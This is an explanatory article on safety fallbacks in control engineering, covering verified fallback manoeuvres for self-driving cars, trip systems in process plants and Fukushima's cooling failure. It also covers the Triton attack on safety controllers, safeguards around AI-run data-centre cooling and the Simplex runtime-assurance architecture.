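# Safe fallbacks in self-driving cars: verifying one known way out instead of modelling every unknown

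## Driving as a control problem and the case for a fallback

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake in place of a human driver. This software works with incomplete information. The car's sensors cannot detect what is around corners or behind parked vans, and the software cannot predict with certainty what a cyclist ahead will do next. Engineers can make such a car safe in two broad ways. They can model everything that might happen and compute the best response, or they can make the much smaller check that, whatever the car does next, it will still have one manoeuvre left that ends somewhere safe, such as braking to a stop in its lane. This manoeuvre is called the *fallback*, and the complex software that drives the rest of the time is called the *nominal controller*.

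The fallback approach comes from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies systems that change over time and the inputs that steer them. Writing down what modelling everything would involve helps show why anyone would settle for a fallback.

### The car as a state-space system

A *state-space model* describes a system by its state and by a rule for how the state changes from one time step to the next:

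$$x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))$$

$$y(k) = h(x(k), v(k))$$

Here $k$ counts the steps, each perhaps a tenth of a second long. For a car the symbols stand for the following:

- $x$, the state: the car's position, heading and speed, the same quantities for every other road user nearby, and slower-changing facts such as how much grip the road offers.
- $u$, the control input: steering angle, accelerator and brake.
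- $w$, the disturbance: whatever changes the state without the car having chosen it. A gust of wind belongs here, and so does another driver's decision to change lane.
- $y$, the observation: camera images, radar and laser returns, wheel-speed readings.
- $v$, the measurement noise: rain on a lens, low sun, a stray reflection.

The function $f$ therefore describes the physics of the car and the behaviour of everyone around it, and $h$ describes the sensors and everything that blocks their view.

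Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, add a discrete *mode* to this description, which records which of several named situations the car is in. A change of mode can alter any part of the model. A tyre blowout changes $f$, because the same steering angle now turns the car differently. A sensor fault changes $h$. When a lorry hides a pedestrian crossing, the car's dynamics stay the same, but the acceptable speeds change because somebody may be standing behind the lorry. Zheng and colleagues call such events *contingencies*, or "known unknowns", because engineers can specify their form at design time, but not when they will happen or how likely they are.

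### What an ideal driver would have to compute

The system is stochastic because $w$ and $v$ are random, at least given the information available to the car. It is *partially observable* because $y$ does not determine $x$. The same camera image could come from a scene with an empty pavement behind the van or one with a child about to run out from behind it. The most the software can infer from its sensors is a *belief state*, the probability of every possible state given all the observations and commands so far. Each new observation updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose that at dusk the chance of a pedestrian at a particular kerb is 1 in 1,000, and that the detector fires for 90% of real pedestrians and for 1% of empty kerbs. After it fires, the chance of a pedestrian is about 8%, so the kerb is probably empty, but a sensible driver would still allow for someone being there.

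A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a system of this kind together with a cost for each state and action. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and command, not on earlier history.) Solving a POMDP means finding a policy, a rule that assigns a command to every belief, with the lowest possible expected total cost. A car that followed such a policy would correctly weigh the pedestrian's 8% probability against the nuisance of braking. It would also edge forward at a blind junction just to see more, because a sharper belief lowers later costs. Zheng and colleagues pose a closely related problem, in which the policy must also keep the car safe for all future time with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, and they note that solving it exactly is intractable.

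Researchers had long known how to find the best policy in polynomial time for a controller that sees the full state, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the finite-horizon problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the controller sees the state only partially. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists expect that they can't be solved in polynomial time. They also showed that, most likely, no efficient online implementation of the optimal policy exists even after an arbitrary amount of precomputation. This result matters more for a car, because it means that doing the heavy computing at the factory would probably not reduce the car's work to quick look-ups.

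Planning is even harder without a fixed end time. Madani and colleagues proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether a policy exists that reaches a given level of performance. This holds whether or not the cost function discounts the distant future.

These worst-case results cover a whole class of problems, including contrived ones, and an ordinary stretch of road may be far easier. Approximate solvers can do well on particular problems, but they lack a general guarantee. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false, no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best one across the whole class. That hardly matters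 for comfort or fuel economy, but avoiding collisions calls for a guarantee.

Even with a faster solver, somebody would have to supply the probabilities, and nobody has the true distribution of $w$ for the driver in the next lane. In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018; CPS means cyber-physical systems, or machinery under computer control), Fulton and Platzer recommend leaving probabilities out of the safety analysis unless a probabilistic answer is good enough. The analysis should instead cover every disturbance within stated bounds. They point out that an event with a probability of 5% may still occur during a long drive. Bounds are also much easier to state than distributions, and the fallback approach depends on that.

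### Why test miles do not settle the matter

Engineers who cannot solve the model might still hope to drive the car until its record is good enough. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out for the research organisation RAND how long that would take. If $R$ is the probability of getting through one mile without a death, then $n$ miles without a death give a confidence of $C = 1 - R^n$ that the car is at least that reliable, so

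$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, its developer would need to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and any death would increase the mileage needed. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet about as safe as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. The estimate would be based on 96 deaths.

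Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, reached a similar conclusion in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, which at 30 miles per hour means 30 million miles of testing. They argued that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means 30 billion miles. Their 30 million is about a ninth of RAND's 275 million for two reasons. They use a death rate per mile about three times RAND's, and they stop at the distance over which one death is expected, whereas 95% confidence takes three times that distance. (A car with exactly the human death rate would have about a 37% chance of covering the shorter distance without a death.) So 30 million miles is a minimum, as the paper makes clear.

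Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that if a developer changes one line of the planning code, the test driving has to start again, because nobody can tell whether the change introduced a new fault. Simulation does not solve this problem, because a simulator that perfectly reproduces the accident rate of the current software may still be wrong about the next version. For example, the new version might, in rare cases, behave in a way that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers are not confused by it, the simulation will not show the resulting accidents.

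The numbers look less hopeless than they did in 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% reduction implies about three of these most serious crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans.

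This is strong evidence about injuries, and it does not contradict the RAND calculation. Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles might be enough to assess injuries and crashes if the cars performed perfectly, but they were pessimistic about deaths. At the average American rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, so a fleet no better than average would still have around a 5% chance of driving that far without one.

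The safety record also depends on where the cars drove and which software they ran. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and its cities have no appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as the exception to the independent study's result. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two need not conflict if they count different kinds of crash, but a total from one city may not hold in another. The demand that every code change reset the count to zero seems too strict to me for small changes, since evidence from one version surely bears somewhat on the next, though no theorem determines how much. Waymo does not rely on mileage alone. It calls its crash data a retrospective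 validation, and in September 2026 it noted that its software goes through a formal safety review before deployment.

### Safe, invariant and recoverable states

Before deployment, engineers need something they can check without waiting for accidents. The obvious candidate is the *safe set*, which contains every state that breaks no safety constraint at this moment. For a car, that mostly means every state without a collision.

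A car in the safe set may still be unable to avoid a crash. For example, a car five metres from a wall at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) has not collided with anything, but if its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, it needs 22.5 metres to stop. Unless it can swerve round the wall, it will crash. In *Inevitable collision states* (2004), Fraichard and Asama gave this name to states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. LaValle's textbook, in its section on *The region of inevitable collision*, shows that this region grows with the square of the speed, as does braking distance, which is $v^2/2b$ for a speed $v$ and a deceleration $b$.

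Software that looks ahead but not far enough has the same problem, and looking further only postpones it. Pek and Althoff point out in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that common motion planners check a trajectory for collisions over a finite horizon of a few seconds, and a collision may be unavoidable directly after it.

The remedy in control theory is to require that the plan end somewhere the car can stay. A *control-invariant set* is a set of safe states in which some available control can keep the system forever. For every $x$ in the set $C$, there is a command $u$ such that $f(x,u,w)$ is also in $C$ for every disturbance $w$ within the bounds. For a car, the simplest example is standing still in a permitted place, with the command "stay put". LaValle shows how weak this requirement is with the example of a car that can only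 drive forwards and enters a dead-end alley. The car is trapped and will hit the end wall if it keeps moving, but it is not in an inevitable collision state, because it can stop and remain there.

The *recoverable set* of a fallback is the set of states from which the fallback takes the car to a control-invariant set without leaving the safe set. If the fallback is "brake as hard as possible in the current lane", the recoverable set is roughly the set of states in which the lane ahead is clear for the car's full stopping distance.

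A car can survive some states outside the recoverable set by using another manoeuvre. For example, a car too close to brake may still be able to swerve. Relying on one fallback therefore limits the car's freedom, but designers can restore some of it by adding manoeuvres. Pek and Althoff combine braking behind the vehicle ahead with moving into an adjacent lane, because at higher speeds a lane change usually needs less distance than a stop. If the method's assumptions hold, the union of the two recoverable sets contains only states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, though not all such states. The time needed to compute this union grows only linearly with the number of road users, whereas computing the full set is impractical in most traffic scenes.

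These sets also depend on the mode. In the scheme of Zheng and colleagues, a hidden crossing shrinks the safe set itself. A loss of grip may shrink only the recoverable set, because the same positions are still free of collisions but the car can stop from fewer of them.

### The inductive argument

A car that starts in a recoverable state can stay in recoverable states without anyone predicting what will happen on the trip. The argument is a short induction.

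Let the car begin at rest in a safe place. It already has a valid fallback, which is to stay there. From then on the software repeats one cycle:

1. The nominal controller proposes a command.
2. A checker works out every state the car and its surroundings could be in one step later, given that command and the bounds on the disturbances.
3. The checker looks for a fallback that would work from all of those states.
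4. If it finds one, the car carries out the command and stores the new fallback. If it does not, the car carries out the next step of the fallback it already has.

Control engineers call such a checker a *safety filter*. If it accepts the command, it has just verified a fallback that the car can use afterwards. If it rejects the command, the car still has a valid fallback, because the remainder of a valid plan is itself a valid plan. Once the fallback ends, the car is in a control-invariant set and can stay there. So a car that has a valid fallback at one step has one at every later step.

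The proof does not depend on how the nominal controller chooses its proposals. The controller could be a neural network that nobody understands, and the worst it could do is make the car brake too often. The filter does not always have to finish in time, because the software treats a timeout as a rejection and the stored fallback is still available. The search is also far smaller than in a POMDP, because it only has to find a workable manoeuvre, not the best one.

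When the checker rejects a new plan, the rest of the old plan is valid only if the original check covered everything other road users might do within the bounds. If the checker had tested the old plan only against a forecast that a cyclist rides straight on, a swerve would invalidate the plan just when the car needs it. Researchers therefore compute *reachable sets*, which contain all the states a road user could be in at a given time, instead of likely paths.

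Pek and Althoff use the same induction but work backwards. They call a state safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another safe state. This definition is circular unless some state is known to be safe independently, so they start with a car at a standstill behind a stopped vehicle. They then go back in small time steps, at each step collecting the states from which the car can reach the previous set without a collision. They prove by induction that every state collected this way is safe indefinitely.

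Fulton and Platzer give the argument a form that a computer can check. Their car drives along a straight line towards a stationary obstacle at position $o$. It is at position $p$ with speed $v$, it can accelerate at $A$ or brake at $B$, and it makes a new choice at the latest after a time $T$. A disturbance of at most $d$, smaller than $B$, may add to its acceleration. The car may accelerate only if

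$$o - \left(p + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}(A+d)T^2\right) > \frac{(v + (A+d)T)^2}{2(B-d)}.$$

The left side is the gap that would remain after accelerating for the whole of $T$ with the disturbance pushing forwards. The right side is the braking distance from the higher speed reached by then, with the disturbance working against the brakes. The car may therefore accelerate only if it will still be able to brake in time one cycle later, but it may always brake. Fulton and Platzer use a formal logic to state the claim that the car never reaches the obstacle, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X can verify proofs in that logic.

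### A worked example

Take a car with a reaction time of 0.5 s, counted from the command to the moment the brakes bite, and a braking deceleration of 5 m/s². From speed $v$ it needs

$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{10}$$

metres to stop. Suppose its sensors give it 30 metres of clear view, up to a bend or the crest of a hill. Setting the stopping distance equal to 30 gives $v^2 + 5v - 300 = 0$, and the positive solution is $v = 15$ m/s. At that speed the car covers 7.5 metres before the brakes bite and 22.5 metres while braking.

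So 15 m/s is the highest speed at which the car can always stop within the distance it can see. This holds whether the bend hides a queue of traffic, a fallen tree or a sofa dropped from a lorry, as long as the object is stationary and the sensors detect it when it comes into view. The software therefore needs no list of such objects and no probability for any of them. Pek and Althoff build this rule into their method by placing an imaginary stationary obstacle at the edge of the sensors' field of view. The car plans to stop short of it, and the obstacle moves back as the car sees further.

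The car is travelling at 15 m/s, 31 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the nominal controller's command is to hold that speed for another step of 0.1 s. The car would travel 1.5 metres in that step, leaving 29.5 metres, half a metre less than the 30 metres it needs to stop. The filter therefore rejects the command, and the car brakes immediately and stops a metre short of the obstacle.

If the car had waited for that one step, it would have hit the object at about 2.2 m/s, the speed of a brisk walk or slow jog. That would not be catastrophic, but each further tenth of a second of delay makes the impact faster. At 31 metres, a passenger would not yet have noticed any trouble. The filter acts at the last step at which the fallback is sure to work, rather than at the first sign of danger.

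### What the argument takes for granted

The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Each row below changes one of the conditions in the example and gives the highest speed from which the car could still stop in time.

| Condition | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| As in the example: 30 m view, 0.5 s reaction, 5 m/s² braking | 15.0 m/s (54 km/h) |
| Slippery road: braking at 2.5 m/s² | 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) |
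| Slower reaction: 1.0 s | 13.0 m/s (47 km/h) |
| Longer view: 60 m | 22.1 m/s (80 km/h) |
| Hidden object approaching at 5 m/s | 10.7 m/s (39 km/h) |

The model of the car's own dynamics must be accurate or err on the side of caution. A car that relies on braking at 5 m/s² but achieves only 2.5 m/s² needs 52.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s, and would hit an obstacle 30 metres away at more than 10 m/s. Fulton and Platzer say that their guarantee holds only while the equations of motion are accurate. They pair it with a monitor that compares the observed motion with the model during the drive, which can detect that the guarantee no longer holds but can't restore the missing grip.

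The argument also needs bounds on what other road users do. The table's last row shows the effect of a modest bound, with a cyclist coming round the bend at 5 m/s and covering 17.5 metres in the 3.5 seconds the car takes to stop from its original speed. Without any bounds, the recoverable set would be nearly empty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a car that is surrounded by others and cannot stop them from driving into it. The choice of bounds is partly a legal and social question, and rules for a safe following distance are one attempt to answer it.

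The formula also depends on detection, because its 30 metres of clear view must be empty road, not just road where the detector found nothing. The software can compute which areas it does not see, so engineers can handle occlusion by assuming there are obstacles in them. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) extends this to moving road users by placing phantom vehicles and pedestrians in the hidden areas that matter for safety. An object in plain view that the software overlooks is much harder to deal with, because nothing indicates that it was missed. The fallback approach reduces the problem of partial observability to determining whether the space the car needs is free, but this still depends on imperfect sensors.

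A fallback needs working brakes and a working computer to apply them. Pek and Althoff assume redundant hardware and set aside the correctness of the software. That is reasonable in a paper about geometry, but in a real car a single fault may disable both the nominal controller and the fallback, for instance if they share a power supply or a camera.

Finally, the induction depends on a state that counts as safe, and for cars that state is nearly always a standstill. Pek and Althoff derive the safety of standing still from traffic rules, under which a car may stand behind a stopped vehicle in a permitted place, and a driver who runs into it is at fault. These rules settle who is responsible for a collision but do not prevent one. Koschi makes a related criticism of *passive safety*, a standard from mobile robotics that requires only that a machine be at rest when a collision occurs. A car could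 meet that standard by stopping so abruptly that the driver behind could not avoid hitting it.

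## Industrial plants: emergency shutdown and AI-run cooling

Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear reactors relied on fallbacks long before self-driving cars did. Their engineers also faced the risk that one fault could disable both the nominal controller and the fallback, so they built the fallback as a separate machine.

In a plant, the nominal controller is the *process control system*, which adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to keep production steady. Guidance on control systems from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that companies install it mainly for economic reasons. The fallback is the *protection system*, or *safety instrumented system*, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. It acts only when a measurement crosses a set limit. It then *trips* the plant, forcing it into a safe state that the designers chose in advance.

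Two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards govern such systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reprints the first edition of IEC 61511 unchanged. Under the standard, designers must define the safe state for every safety function and list states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as several units venting gas to the same flare at once. A control system that does not meet the standard must be independent enough that its failures cannot compromise the protection system.

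The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996) summarises similar rules for American reactors. If any single component of the control system fails, a complete and reliable protection system must remain. If the protection system loses power or is disconnected, it must fail into a safe state, or at least one that its designers have shown to be acceptable.

### One trip, step by step

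A vessel that receives gas through a pipe might normally run at 8 bar and be able to withstand 16 bar. If the control system's pressure sensor drifts and reads too low, the controller opens the feed valve further and the real pressure climbs.

1. Three other pressure sensors, which belong to the protection system and have their own cables, measure the real pressure.
2. A logic unit compares each reading with a trip point of 12 bar and acts when at least two of the three exceed it. A single sensor stuck at a low reading therefore cannot prevent a trip, and a single sensor stuck at a high reading cannot cause one.
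3. The logic unit cuts the power to a separate shut-off valve. The power was holding this valve open against a spring, so the spring now closes it. A severed cable would have had the same effect.
4. No more gas enters, and the pressure stops rising.
5. The valve stays closed until an operator resets it. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves, unless the designers can justify it.

This sequence closes the valve regardless of why the pressure rose, whether from a drifting sensor, a bug in the control software or an operator's mistake.

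The trip point has to allow for delay, just as a car's stopping distance includes the distance it covers before the brakes take effect. Suppose the feed pipe is too narrow to raise the pressure by more than 0.5 bar per second, and the sensors, logic and valve together take 4 seconds to act. The pressure can then rise by at most 2 bar after it crosses the trip point of 12 bar, so it peaks at 14 bar or below. The plant could still recover from any pressure up to 14 bar, so tripping at 12 leaves 2 bar to spare. Here the width of the pipe limits the disturbance, whereas a car's designers have to rely on assumptions about other drivers.

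Plants also use *interlocks*, which block a dangerous command before it takes effect, for example by keeping a hatch locked while the vessel is under pressure. A car's safety filter acts like an interlock when it rejects a command, while carrying out the fallback corresponds to a trip.

### Integrity levels and a short calculation

A trip can also fail, for example if the shut-off valve has rusted open since it was last moved. HSE notes that valves and other actuators are often the least reliable part. Engineers therefore give each safety function a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed. The IEC standards group these probabilities into four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. For functions that must work continuously, the standards instead limit the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

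| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour, if in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

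To find the level that the gas vessel needs, start with how often the control system will cause trouble. IEC 61511 does not let designers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than $10^{-5}$ times per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is 0.0876 failures per year, or about one in 11 years. If the company will tolerate a burst vessel once in 10,000 years, the trip may fail with a probability of at most

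$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0876} \approx 0.00114,$$

or 1 in 876. That falls within SIL 2, though close to its strict end, so a SIL 2 trip that fails once in 200 demands would not be good enough. An operator watching an alarm would be far worse. HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to take the right action is 1 in 10, and its best is 1 in 100.

This calculation assumes that the control system and the trip fail independently. Suppose they share a sensor that causes one in every hundred of the control system's dangerous failures. The trip does not work in those cases, because it receives the same wrong reading. The vessel then bursts from this cause alone about once in 1,140 years, nearly nine times as often as the company will tolerate, however good the rest of the trip is.

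Voting has the same weakness. If each of three sensors misses a dangerous pressure 2% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more miss it only about 0.12% of the time. But if a technician calibrates all three wrongly, the vote gives no protection. HSE recommends using different kinds of equipment to guard against such shared failures.

The figures also depend on regular testing, because a valve that sits open for years can seize without anyone noticing. If a component develops such hidden faults at a rate $\lambda$ and technicians test it at intervals of $T$, its average probability of failure on demand is roughly $\lambda T/2$. A valve that seizes once in 50 years on average will be stuck on about 1% of demands if technicians test it every year, and about 2% if they test it every two years.

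The standard treats SIL 4 as a level to avoid, because such reliability is hard to achieve and maintain. If the analysis shows that SIL 4 is needed, designers should consider making the process less dangerous or adding another independent layer of protection, such as a relief valve.

### Fukushima: a shutdown that still needed cooling

HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as closing off the plant or cutting its power, from active ones, which must continue for the plant to stay safe. The gas vessel needs only a passive one. A nuclear reactor needs both, because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops.

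The amount of this *decay heat* follows roughly from a textbook approximation, the Way–Wigner formula:

$$\frac{P}{P_0} \approx 0.0622\left(t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right)$$

Here $P_0$ is the reactor's power before shutdown, $t$ is the time since shutdown and $T$ is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. A reactor that has run at full power for a year still produces about 6% of its former heat one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. For a reactor with a thermal power of 2,000 megawatts, 1% is 20 megawatts, enough to boil away about 9 kilograms of water every second.

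Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant were running when an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011. Sensors detected the ground motion and shut all three down automatically, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report. Every control rod went in, according to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator. The earthquake also cut the plant's outside power supply, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed.

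About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami wave that reached a height of 14–15 metres came over seawalls designed for 5.5 metres. It wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled many of the generators, and it flooded generators and their electrical connections. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current. The plant's designers had relied on batteries to cover such a blackout for up to eight hours. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and melted, and hydrogen explosions damaged three of the reactor buildings. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 escaped the flooding and kept that reactor cool.

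TEPCO's *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* attributes the accident to the failure of cooling. In control theory terms, a shut-down reactor is in a control-invariant set only while something keeps removing its heat. The command that keeps it safe is "keep cooling", which takes water and usually electricity. The American criteria therefore require that systems for removing residual heat work on either off-site or on-site power. At Fukushima Daiichi, one natural disaster knocked out both kinds of power within an hour.

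So a fallback's designers have to ask how long the car or plant can stay in its final state and what it needs while there. If it needs power, communications or somebody's help, those are as much a part of the fallback as the brakes or control rods. HSE likewise treats every utility that active protection depends on as part of the protective system.

### Triton: an attack on the protection system itself

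In 2017 attackers installed malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant. Hart Energy says earlier reports had identified the plant as the Petro Rabigh complex in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Triconex units made by Schneider Electric, were designed to shut the plant down in an emergency.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers moved from the company's office network to its plant network and from there to the safety system. The Triton malware then altered the safety controllers' software in memory, giving the attackers complete remote control of the controllers. The attackers could have stopped the controllers from shutting down the plant in an emergency, or made them operate unsafely.

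Bugs in the malware prevented this. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly, the plant automatically entered a safe state, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. The FBI dates the attacks to June and August 2017 and attributes the malware to a Russian government research institute. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment that alleges an employee of the institute and his co-conspirators caused two emergency shutdowns and designed the malware to make the plant look normal while it ran unsafely.

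The attack is evidence both for and against the design. The controllers responded to a fault in themselves by shutting the plant down, as a protection system should, even though no one had foreseen this particular malware. But the plant was also lucky, because more careful programmers might have left the safety controllers unable to act while still appearing to work.

Integrity levels offer little help against attackers. A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 describes faults that occur independently of when the plant needs protection, but an attacker can disable the trip and then cause the emergency. According to IEC 61511, engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively.

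Physical separation offers stronger protection. The FBI recommends isolated networks for safety systems, with one-way gateways where other software needs their data. It also recommends locked cabinets and an alarm whenever somebody turns a controller's key switch to the position that allows reprogramming. These measures restore the independence that the attackers had bypassed, but make the controllers less convenient for engineers to maintain.

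### A learned controller for data-centre cooling

The trip on the gas vessel would work the same way if a neural network ran the feed valve. IEC 61511 gives an ordinary control system hardly any credit for safety, so replacing it with a learned one leaves most of the safety calculation unchanged.

The exception is how often the controller triggers the trip. If the learned controller drove the vessel to the trip point once every two years instead of once in 11, the vessel would burst about once in 1,750 years with the same trip, nearly six times too often. Because the trip sometimes fails, it is adequate only with a nominal controller that rarely triggers it, whereas a fallback proved to work every time would allow any nominal controller. HSE advises companies to treat a learning system that directly controls a process as novel and to assess the risks accordingly.

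The best-known plant under AI control is the cooling system of Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to the operators, who found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. Gamble and Gao reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that the AI was now setting the equipment directly. Every five minutes it received readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software chose the one that would save the most energy within the safety constraints.

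The software dropped low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The chosen action then went from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own limits. If the AI still violated a constraint, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also end AI control at any time, and the conventional rules would take over smoothly. Gamble and Gao list eight such mechanisms but do not report how often any of them was triggered.

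The fallback here is the conventional controller that ran the plant before, because running servers need constant cooling and turning everything off would not work. This is an active safe state, like that of a shut-down reactor, though the risk is mainly to equipment and service.

The reported saving in energy per unit of cooling grew from 12% when the AI took over to around 30% nine months later. Google had restricted the AI to a narrow operating range for safety, accepting smaller savings. The baseline was the data centres' own past performance, so other changes over those months may have contributed.

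### A live trial in two buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran a stronger test in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that bring the most reward over time, and here the reward was for low energy use. Working with Trane, a maker of building-management systems, they used the software to control the chillers, pumps and cooling towers at a university campus and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the equipment on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the first two hours after each handover. Under the AI, cooling used 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the complex. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the savings at a typical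 plant might be larger.

The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on their results. The software could guarantee the constraints on actions, such as a permitted range for a water-temperature setting, by never considering an action outside them. The constraints on results depended on predictions. Every five minutes the software generated about 100,000 permitted actions, and for each one a group of neural networks predicted energy use and the quantities under constraint. It kept an action only if

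$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction for a quantity, $\sigma$ is how much they disagree, $\alpha$ is a caution factor and $u$ is the limit. With a limit of 8°C for the water and $\alpha = 1$, an action with a prediction of 7.2°C passes if the networks disagree by 0.5°C but not if they disagree by 1°C.

This check resembles a safety filter but is weaker than the one in the inductive argument, because it relies on the networks' predictions being accurate and nobody proved that the conventional controller could bring the building back within its limits from every state the AI might create. Luo and colleagues needed such a proof less because the building's operators could accept small violations of the constraints on results. Overall, the AI met those constraints about as often as the conventional controller, which also broke some of them. The building-management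 system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the equipment. A modification also let the system switch safely between the AI and normal control.

The researchers met two problems that would matter for any safety filter. First, the building managers' constraints sometimes conflicted so badly that no permitted action remained, and the researchers had to work out with the managers which constraints were necessary. Second, the networks had trained on data from the conventional controller, which had kept many settings constant, so their predictions often depended on the building's state alone and not on the proposed action. A filter with that defect cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. The ordinary measure of prediction error did not reveal the defect, so the researchers wrote tests that changed one setting at a time and compared the predicted effect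 with what cooling engineers would expect.

Data Centre Magazine (2026) calls Google's system the industry's most visible use of machine learning in data-centre operations and credits it with a 40% cut in cooling energy, more than Gamble and Gao reported for direct control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) bases its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling on the two buildings, which it describes as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The savings at those sites are well supported, but there is much less public evidence on how the fallbacks perform over years of use.

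### Why plants are easier than roads

A plant's engineers know the equipment they have to protect, down to the width of its pipes. The equipment stays in one place, and it ages and its sensors drift slowly enough for regular tests to catch many faults. Fences keep most outsiders away, and the people inside are trained staff. By contrast, a car meets thousands of strangers on an ordinary day, any of whom may do something its designers did not expect.

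The hazard is also easier to measure. A pressure gauge responds directly to the pressure that could burst a vessel, and comparing its reading with a limit takes very simple logic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that the traditional approach to safety requires engineers to understand the critical components almost completely, so they keep those components small and separate from the rest. But to check whether the road ahead is clear, a car's guard has to recognise other vehicles and people, and may need machine learning to do so. They suggest using several different methods of perception and layers of progressively simpler guards, which reduces the trust placed in any one learned component but doesn't remove it.

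Finally, most plants are safe once they are shut down. After the shut-off valve closes, the gas vessel can stand for weeks while engineers look for the fault. A car that stops in a traffic lane, however, can still be hit from behind.

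## The Simplex architecture and automatic ground avoidance in the F-16

Closing a valve makes a gas vessel safe, but an aircraft with faulty flight software still needs something to fly it. Its fallback has to be a second controller, and its designers need a rule for when that controller takes over.

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues published the *Simplex architecture* in the 1990s as a way to upgrade a machine's control software while the machine was running. A Simplex system pairs an untrusted nominal controller with a simple fallback that engineers have verified. Decision logic monitors the machine's state and gives control to the fallback before the machine leaves the fallback's recoverable set. Simplex is an early form of *runtime assurance*, in which engineers check a system while it operates because they cannot prove in advance that its main software is correct.

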